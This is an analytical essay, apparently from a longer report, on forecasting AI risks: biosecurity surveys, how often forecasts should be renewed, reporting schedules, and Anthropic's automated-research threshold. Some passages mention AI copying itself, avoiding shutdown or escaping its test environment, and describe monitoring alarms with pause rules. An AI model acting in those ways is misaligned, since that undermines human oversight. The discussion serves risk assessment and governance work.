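The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%.

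The participants also considered thirteen capabilities that AI might gain. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting failed laboratory experiments. If AI did this in a test in the first quarter of 2026, the median expert would put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants didn't expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. But by April 2025, about two months after they made that forecast, the institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top team.

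The forecast's age explains little of this error. OpenAI had announced o3 before the survey closed, so most of the error was probably there when the experts answered. The experts knew a great deal about biology, and 78% had a doctorate, but the institute had not chosen them for their knowledge of AI.

The conditional forecast was still usable because it didn't depend on when people expected AI to pass. Someone can be badly wrong about the speed of AI progress and still judge well what an attacker could do with a better assistant.

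### Can 1.5% simply replace 0.3%?

TIME reported the finding under a headline about AI making pandemics five times more likely, which treats 1.5% as the new forecast. That is correct if every expert revised exactly as they had said they would, because the new median would then be the median of the conditional answers, 1.5%.

But a conditional answer assumes that the person learns about this one event and nothing else. By the time somebody uses it, other things have happened that may lower the risk, such as the extra biological safeguards that Anthropic switched on for a new Claude model in 2025. The correct forecast is the probability of an epidemic given the test result and everything else learned since.

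The early date also complicates the forecast. An expert who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s might take a pass by early 2026 as a sign that AI in general was years ahead of her expectations. Her 1.5% would then include the danger from many other abilities, and it would be too high if AI had advanced unusually fast on this test but less elsewhere.

A later survey suggests that the replacement would be a mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts collected after August 2025 from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The question was also slightly broader this time, since an outbreak with $1 trillion in damage counted even if fewer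 than 100,000 people died.

These were mostly or entirely different people, and the choice of participants could easily move the median, since a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Some may not have heard about o3's result. But if most had heard about it and agreed with the first group's conditional forecast, their median should have been much closer to 1.5%.

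The first group's answers also look inconsistent. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce a live influenza virus. That was lower than their estimate for a good score on a written test, although the influenza ability is far more alarming. With only 46 experts, random variation could account for the small difference, but it doesn't explain why the influenza estimate wasn't much higher. The experts may have used "about five times the baseline" as a general answer for any serious warning sign.

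It is also unclear how well they represent their field. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* notes that the institute invited about 1,500 experts, telling them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and that 3% took part. People who accept such an invitation may worry about the subject more than their colleagues do.

The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their forecasts had risen as they said they would. Until it does, 1.5% is best treated as a provisional figure and a reason to repeat the survey soon.

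The experts also forecast the effect of safeguards, which an official may need to know more than the risk itself. In the influenza scenario, their median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. That drop is about nine tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% applies only to the influenza scenario, so it doesn't show how far the same measures would lower the 1.5%.

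### Why some results would leave a forecast unchanged

Soon after GPT-5 came out, METR published a pilot study of conditional forecasts about AI research, carried out with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute counts both larger computers and better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power and a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

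The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the forecasts would be 20.5% and 18%. That result would remove most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their forecasts.

Both groups said they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many already expected this by 2027. Suppose a superforecaster gives it a 90% chance. Her 8% forecast of acceleration can then rise to at most 8.9%. If it would rise to 8.5%, the formula gives

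(8% − 0.90 × 8.5%) / 0.10 = 3.5%

for the case in which AI fails. She should react much more strongly to a failure than to a success, so an organiser who asks only about success will miss the more informative answer.

The two groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to society. Participants considered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when everyone assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

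Part of the reason is that participants understood the condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

A forecast tied to a threshold is also hard to use when the measured value approaches the threshold but doesn't reach it. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate covers one company and uses a different measure from the survey's, but even a doubling that matched the survey's scope and measure would leave an official without a forecast, because participants answered only for larger accelerations. Asking about two or three levels of acceleration would let a user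 estimate the forecasts for levels in between.

### The search for events that would settle the argument

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the most informative conditions for AI risk as a whole. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it had eleven people who were sceptical about the danger and eleven who were concerned look for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

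The discussion changed the forecasts little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk was getting more attention after GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more after such a finding, and the concerned group would worry less if there was none, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

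The institute gives an example of how informative the better questions were for individuals. A concerned participant starts at 25% and gives an event a 20% chance. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The expected squared revision is

0.20 × 0.188² + 0.80 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0088.

The total movement she should expect between now and 2100 is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so this one question accounts for about 5% of it. An organiser who updated her forecast only when this question resolved would miss the other 95%, though much of that may not happen until long after 2030.

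The two groups also tended to need different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research on making AI behave as intended, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A research breakthrough could therefore lower the concerned group's forecasts and hardly affect the sceptics'.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mainly because such a change among people they trust would suggest that important new evidence had appeared. The condition is reasonable, but an organiser can check it only by surveying those peers again, which conditional forecasts were supposed to make unnecessary.

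### Did forecasters revise as they had promised?

A laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit, provides a partial test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters turned off.

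Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 people with it (5.2%). But participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. That last difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Before the results came out, the 77 forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The organisers had also wanted participants to state in advance how different results would change their forecasts of an outbreak.

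Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the real result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The group moved in the expected direction, but it is unknown whether individuals revised their forecasts as they had said they would, because Parry and colleagues don't compare each person's revision with their earlier statement. The conditional forecasts they publish are for a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded, 0.7% if AI raised success from 5% to 25%, and 1.3% if half succeeded.

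The 30 people who didn't change their forecasts may have been right. The trial had so few successes that it can't rule out that AI multiplies a novice's chances by as much as 2.6. The forecasters' medians of 12% and 27% imply a factor of about 2.25, which is within that range. The trial therefore showed that they had expected too many successes in both groups, but not whether they had overestimated how much AI helps.

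Surprise doesn't seem to explain who revised. Of the 15 people whose predictions about the trial were most accurate, 6 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. If people had revised because the result surprised them, those with worse predictions should have revised more often. The participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and their answers had moved closer together, so some of them may have been responding to the group. A cleaner test would collect the second answer before showing participants one another's forecasts.

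The two surveys also give different conditional forecasts. In early 2025, the experts said that a good score on a virology test would raise the risk fivefold. The later group said that a fivefold increase in novices' success at lab work, which is much more direct evidence of danger, would roughly double the risk. An official who had only one of these numbers could write it into a plan as "what experts would think" without knowing how much it depended on who had answered.

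The trial's result is already becoming outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models of mid-2025 had often given wrong advice, for instance about which pieces of DNA to use, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. The forecasters had expected a success rate with AI of only 7% if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Better advice won't give novices manual skill, but if bad advice was a large part of why participants failed, those forecasts may be too low.

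### Conditions met on paper and events nobody listed

The virology test and the laboratory trial show that a condition can be met as worded without the danger people had in mind. Models could match a top team at troubleshooting on a screen, but models from around the same time gave novices little measurable help in completing the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues point out that tests like the virology one leave out manual skill and don't measure whether a beginner knows what to ask. One participant in METR's pilot similarly worried that developers would train their models for RE-Bench, even unintentionally, and get high scores without the broader ability.

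More specific conditions would help. The biosecurity survey could have asked for the risk if AI matched the virologists but didn't help novices do better in a laboratory, which is roughly what happened. But thirteen capabilities that may each be present or absent give 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, too many to ask about. Multiplying the separate increases in risk doesn't work either, because several capabilities may reflect the same underlying progress. The institute thinks AI has probably met a second of the survey's conditions, on long written questions about biological threats, but the experts' separate answers don't show how much risk that adds to the first.

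A test also stops being useful for updating a forecast once nearly every new model passes it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that AI systems quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has stayed useful for longer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model a score of about 54%, which leaves room for improvement, but the experts' forecast has no further step for a model that beats the top team.

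Finally, the conditional answers go out of date. Suppose somebody publishes a much cheaper way to make viruses, a development nobody had listed. The expert's 1.5% and 0.17% would both be too low. The formula would still combine them into a precise-looking number, which would also be too low, and nothing in the forecast would show that it needed renewing.

Broad scenarios can cover more of these surprises than single test scores can. In the ninth round of its monthly panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to make many of their risk forecasts under different scenarios of AI progress, partly to estimate how much fast progress would increase risk. To use these forecasts, an official would have to decide which scenario the world was in, and people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about that too.

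## How often should forecasts behind governance decisions be renewed?

In the earlier cost example, the best interval was five months because each extra month of a forecast's age added $4,000 to a government office's monthly costs. The $4,000 figure depends on what the office is deciding. A month-old forecast can be adequate for planning next year's research grants but useless to someone who must act tonight.

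How often a forecast should be renewed depends mostly on how much time people have to make the decision and how easily they can undo it. The time available limits the evidence that can arrive before they have to act. If they can reverse the decision next month, the forecast only has to hold until then.

| Decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | Main evidence | When to renew the forecast |
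|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run | Hours | Easily | Direct measurement | Every few months, before any alarm |
| Approving a release | Weeks | Only if the company keeps control of the model | Direct measurement, then a forecast | After each model's tests |
| Risk report or regulator's inquiry | Months | Usually | Both | Every three months at the current pace |
| Statute or public investment | Years | Slowly or not at all | Forecast | Yearly, and again just before the vote or contract |

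### Decisions within hours or weeks

If a monitoring system raises an alarm because a model in training seems to be trying to leave its test environment, nobody has time to survey experts. The company needs to know what the model did, and it needs a previously agreed instruction about when to stop.

A forecast helps to set that instruction. Say a pause costs $2 million and letting a dangerous run continue costs $1 billion, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.2%. Forecasters put that chance at 1 in 10,000 on an ordinary day. The alarm sounds on 90% of dangerous days and 1% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance of danger is

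0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%,

and the company should stop. It should still stop if the true daily chance is four times lower than the forecast, or any amount higher. The forecast can therefore be several months old without changing the instruction, while the monitoring has to run all the time.

Reviewers have weeks to assess a model before release, and they mostly need measurements. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests itself.

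Tests can't show how many people will misuse a model, or what it will be able to do once somebody connects it to better tools. Those questions need forecasts, and the test results are important evidence for forecasters. A reviewer should therefore ask forecasters after the tests and before the decision, even if they answered recently. A few well-informed people could answer in a day, and conditional forecasts prepared in advance could cover the results that reviewers expect.

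How far ahead these forecasts must extend depends on how the company releases the model. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did when the US government ordered it to in June. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't get them back. Reviewers then need a forecast of what people could do with the model years later.

### Decisions within months or years

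Readers rely on a company's risk report until the next one appears, so the report needs a forecast as well as measurements. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old by the time the next one comes out.

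At November's doubling time of 3.6 months, the task length that AI can handle grows in seven months by a factor of

2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8.

With reports every three months, the greatest age is four months and the factor is about 2.2. That is still large, but a forecaster can more plausibly anticipate one doubling than two. At this pace, three months between updates seems a sensible upper limit for the few numbers that matter most. Other material, such as descriptions of security procedures, can probably be updated less often.

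A regulator investigating a company may need forecasts from two dates. To judge whether the company acted reasonably in July, for example, the regulator needs the forecasts available then, because later ones would bring in hindsight. It also needs new forecasts to decide what the company must do next.

Legislation takes longer, but it can still depend on a recent forecast. Suppose a parliament commissions a forecast and votes on the resulting bill 18 months later. If the expected squared revision is 0.002 a month, as in the earlier example, it adds up to 0.036 by the vote, which corresponds to a typical move of 19 percentage points. Even the slower-moving forecast about 2050 would typically move by 10 points.

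A new forecast a few weeks before the vote would be useful even though the parliament has moved slowly. Legislators could ask a small panel to update the two or three numbers the bill depends on, and use the existing large survey for background instead of commissioning another.

The same applies to public investment. A government that plans a computing centre over four years can change the plan cheaply until it signs the construction contract. It should therefore renew the forecast before each large contract, even if the annual update is only a few months old.

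### What the official schedules require

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the science by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Its *First key update* (2025), on capabilities and risks, followed on 15 October, and its *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards, came out on 25 November.

The organisers added these shorter updates because the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. In the foreword to the first update, which Mila reproduces, they wrote that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer by the people who lead the report, gives the example of models that reason at length before answering, which were a recent development in January but had millions of daily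 users by October.

The two updates came out within six weeks of each other but covered different subjects, so updates on any one subject were less frequent than that. Someone following capabilities waited almost nine months for the first update. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to reassess their whole safety framework at least once a year. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and may use surveys and aggregate forecasts to do so. This estimate is part of the framework, so it can be twice as old as the model report that officials read alongside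 it.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must produce one report a year and can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

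OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their testing mainly to changes in their models. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead applied to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a danger threshold for which the company had no safeguards report. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Later versions call for regular testing but don't set those intervals.

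| Schedule | Calendar rule | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Full edition about once a year | Shorter updates on important developments |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Model reports every six months, framework every year | Material changes in risk, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Framework every year, internal-use summaries normally every three months | New models, and critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
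| UN scientific panel (2025) | One report and up to two updates a year | None fixed |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Risk report every three to six months | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | None fixed | A deployment that may reach a new danger threshold |
| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | Every three months of fine-tuning | Sixfold increase in effective compute |

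The calendar rules in the table mostly set deadlines for reports and tests. A company could meet every deadline while repeating last year's forecast. Apart from the EU's timeline estimates, none of them clearly requires anyone to ask forecasters again.

### When the calendar should give way to a trigger

A calendar rule is easy to check. Anyone can see whether six months have passed, and the company can't put off a report because the news is bad. But models don't improve on a schedule. If a company publishes in August and has a breakthrough in September, readers may have only the old assessment until February.

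A trigger can prompt a response in September if somebody notices the breakthrough and agrees that it counts. The three companies once used numerical triggers, such as a doubling of effective compute, but have since moved towards phrases like "significantly more capable". The change is reasonable because a model can use four times the compute without becoming more dangerous, or become much more dangerous with no extra training compute. But the new wording lets each company decide whether its own trigger has been met.

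Anthropic's policy requires an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days of the company "determining" that it has one. If determining this takes three months, the public may wait four months for the analysis without the company missing its deadline.

Anthropic has also tried shorter intervals. Its first policy required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had risen fourfold or a model had received three months of improvements since its main training. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six, because teams had been prioritizing frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. Slow surveys involve the same trade-off between speed and care. A quarterly update of a few numbers between full assessments would avoid most of this trade-off.

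Readers also need time between updates. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says that the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and that nearly all of it was new and worth having. Few officials could absorb that much every month.

News of a safeguard failure needs a separate, faster rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse covered in the same report. The lapse lasted eleven months and ended in April, and publication came on 14 August. No forecast was needed to see that the filters were off, so better forecasting would not have brought the news out sooner. A deadline that starts when somebody discovers the problem, like those for incidents in California and the EU, suits such cases better.

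### Anthropic's August report: age, judgement or disclosure?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company would reach it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. The normal rate must be at least the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

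This is how the company's public position changed in 2026, partly from the wording that Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date of the risk report |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report and puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | In its share prospectus, it warns that it might recognise an acceleration only afterwards |
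| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review |
| 10 November | Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

METR's staff had read the private version of the August report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. They also judged that the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

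The difference between the public and private versions of one Anthropic report came mainly from a failure of disclosure, and the age of the data can't explain it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". SiliconANGLE reported that the company did tell the public it had become less confident in its assessment, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

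Judgement mattered too, because 1.97 and 2 are almost equal. If we treat METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3, as a 90% range on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation on that scale is about 0.25, and a central estimate of 1.97 leaves a 48% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it presumably considered a factor above 2 somewhat less likely than that. "Less than 2" could have been its honest best guess, but a reader would be unlikely to realise that the claim had close to an even chance of being wrong.

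It may even have been correct. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded in early November that the company had crossed it by then, though she had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted report.

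Age seems to have contributed less to August's understatement. The factor was 1.97 on July's figures and about 2 in METR's October assessment, so the estimate had barely changed. If Anthropic had published again in September with the same caution, it might well have repeated "less than 2".

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts show how little updating a forecast can help when important evidence hasn't been disclosed. They came out two days after the public report and still made November's acceleration look very unlikely. The forecasters had probably finished most of their work before the report appeared, but the most useful evidence was a number that Anthropic had already recorded and that they weren't allowed to see.

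Outsiders also couldn't see all the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models' scores alone can look like one jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes the single-jump explanation much harder to defend.

Age did make the consequences worse. METR's review came 83 days after publication and 113 days after the coverage date. Another METR review of the same report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came 67 days after publication, although it was fairly light and used only the internal report. Anthropic's policy for formal outside reviews asks for comments within 30 days of receipt. A first response on that schedule could have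 corrected the public's impression in mid-September, and the fuller investigation could have followed.

### A threshold met by forecast

The 10 November announcement and the August figure could both be right, because the announcement concerned future models and the overall pace of progress, while the figure described progress so far. The day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

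It makes sense to count an expected doubling, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. But the word "expect" was in the policy by 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date, so Anthropic could have made the same kind of determination then if its forecasts had supported it. Outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts changed in the meantime or only the company's reading of them did.

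Zinner found nothing in the prospectus about which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't supply these details because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts of future models' results. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason to hide technical details, but a weaker reason to hide a date and a probability, which would let others check the forecast later.

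The announcement also exposed a gap in the triggers. Anthropic's off-cycle reports are about individual models, but a general acceleration may come from many small improvements in how a company uses several models, even if no single model looks significantly riskier than the last. A trigger for overall pace would close this gap. The news came out in a securities filing that Anthropic amended twice in 15 days, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

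That trigger should go off before the estimate reaches 2. With the uncertainty in METR's range, an estimate would fall below 2 half the time when the true factor was exactly 2. To catch a true factor of 2 nine times out of ten, the company would have to start a review when its estimate reached

2 × e^(−1.28 × 0.25) ≈ 1.45.

A review at that level would sometimes find nothing, but it is far less burdensome than the full set of precautions. Anthropic suggests in the policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

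Another option is to track a measure that rises sooner, such as how much AI speeds up each researcher. Cotra explains why this number should rise well before overall progress doubles. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency contribute equally to a normal year's progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. In her simple model, experiments and researchers' work matter equally for efficiency, so the researchers' work has to speed up by 3² = 9 times.

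A fourfold speed-up would double the rate of efficiency gains and raise overall progress by a factor of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. An organiser who measured researchers' speed every month would therefore see a large change while the main threshold was still some way off. Allowing for other reasonable assumptions, Cotra estimates that doubling progress would at first take a speed-up of roughly four to nine times. She thinks it may now take about ten times, because AI has already helped to find the easier improvements. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

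Such reports need careful collection. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The original argument did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but METR still accepted it, largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR also asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change early.

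### How climate scientists update between assessments

Climate science has a similar problem with slow reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body, published its assessments of the physical science in 2013 and 2021. Since 2023 the climate scientist Piers Forster and many colleagues have published *Indicators of Global Climate Change* every year. They update a short list of numbers, such as emissions and human-caused warming, without reassessing the whole of climate science. Their methods are as close as possible to those of the 2021 assessment.

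One of those numbers is the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit and have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The 2021 assessment put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, and the annual update put it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025.

People emitted roughly 200 billion tonnes in those five years. A reader of the 2021 assessment could have subtracted that amount to get 300 billion, still more than twice the updated estimate. The other 170 billion tonnes of the fall came from newer data and revised calculations. Users can often adjust for expected change themselves, but they need a new estimate to account for new data and revised calculations.

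For AI, this suggests a full assessment every year or two and a much shorter update every quarter. Each update would ask the same panel the same questions and present the answers alongside the latest measurements. The International AI Safety Report's Key Updates are a step in this direction, though the two in 2025 covered different subjects instead of repeating the same questions.

The comparison is limited because thermometers measure much the same thing every year, and the planet's average temperature changes far more slowly than AI capabilities do. Kinniment and colleagues emphasise in the title of METR's November update that the AI capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Whenever a test changed, the people running an AI series would have to use the old and new tests side by side for a while, so that readers could separate progress from the effect of the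 new test.

### Can the rules stay fixed while the numbers change?

Companies need time to comply with rules. If a government changed its safety requirements every time a forecast moved, a developer might finish building safeguards for a standard that had already been replaced. The usual reply is that the rule can stay the same while the forecast it relies on is updated. For example, a law could require extra testing whenever an independent panel puts the chance of a specified accident within a year above 10%, and the panel would update its estimate every quarter.

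This works less smoothly than it sounds, because forecasts contain noise. Suppose the justified probability stays at 9% and the panel's published figure varies randomly around it, with a standard deviation of two points. Each figure then has a 31% chance of being above 10%. With quarterly figures, the chance of at least one false crossing in a year is

1 − 0.69⁴ ≈ 77%,

and with monthly figures it is about 99%. If each crossing switched an expensive duty on and the next figure switched it off, companies would be right to complain.

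A better rule would start a review, rather than impose a duty, when a forecast crosses the threshold. Lawmakers could also set a lower level for removing the duty than for imposing it, for example 6% instead of 10%. They could guarantee at least six months' notice before any requirement changes, with an exception for urgent dangers. These changes would not require the panel to ask less often.

Lobbying is harder to deal with. Once a number triggers costs for companies, they have a reason to influence who sits on the panel, which evidence it sees and how the question is worded. More frequent rounds give them more chances to do this, but each figure also lasts less time, so influencing one is worth less. A company that talks an annual panel down from 12% to 8% benefits from the lower figure for a year. With a quarterly panel, it benefits for three months and then has to persuade the panelists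 again, when they may have seen new evidence.

The definitions, which last much longer, then become the more attractive target. Anthropic's automated-research threshold shows how much can depend on them. The company revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of those revisions concerned this threshold. In July it specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic explained the change openly, and its reason is defensible, since the threshold is meant to identify progress that feeds on itself. But Anthropic also had to apply its own definition to itself, in a report whose coverage date was one week after the change.

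In this case the rule changed more often than the published assessment, contrary to the assumption in the reply. A regulator could ask for at least one full reporting period between a change in a threshold and its first use, with results reported under both the old and new definitions during that time. Definitions do go out of date and need revision, as the quicksort question in the researchers' survey did. Reviewing them annually, as SB 53 requires for company frameworks, is probably often enough, provided a review can start early in an emergency.
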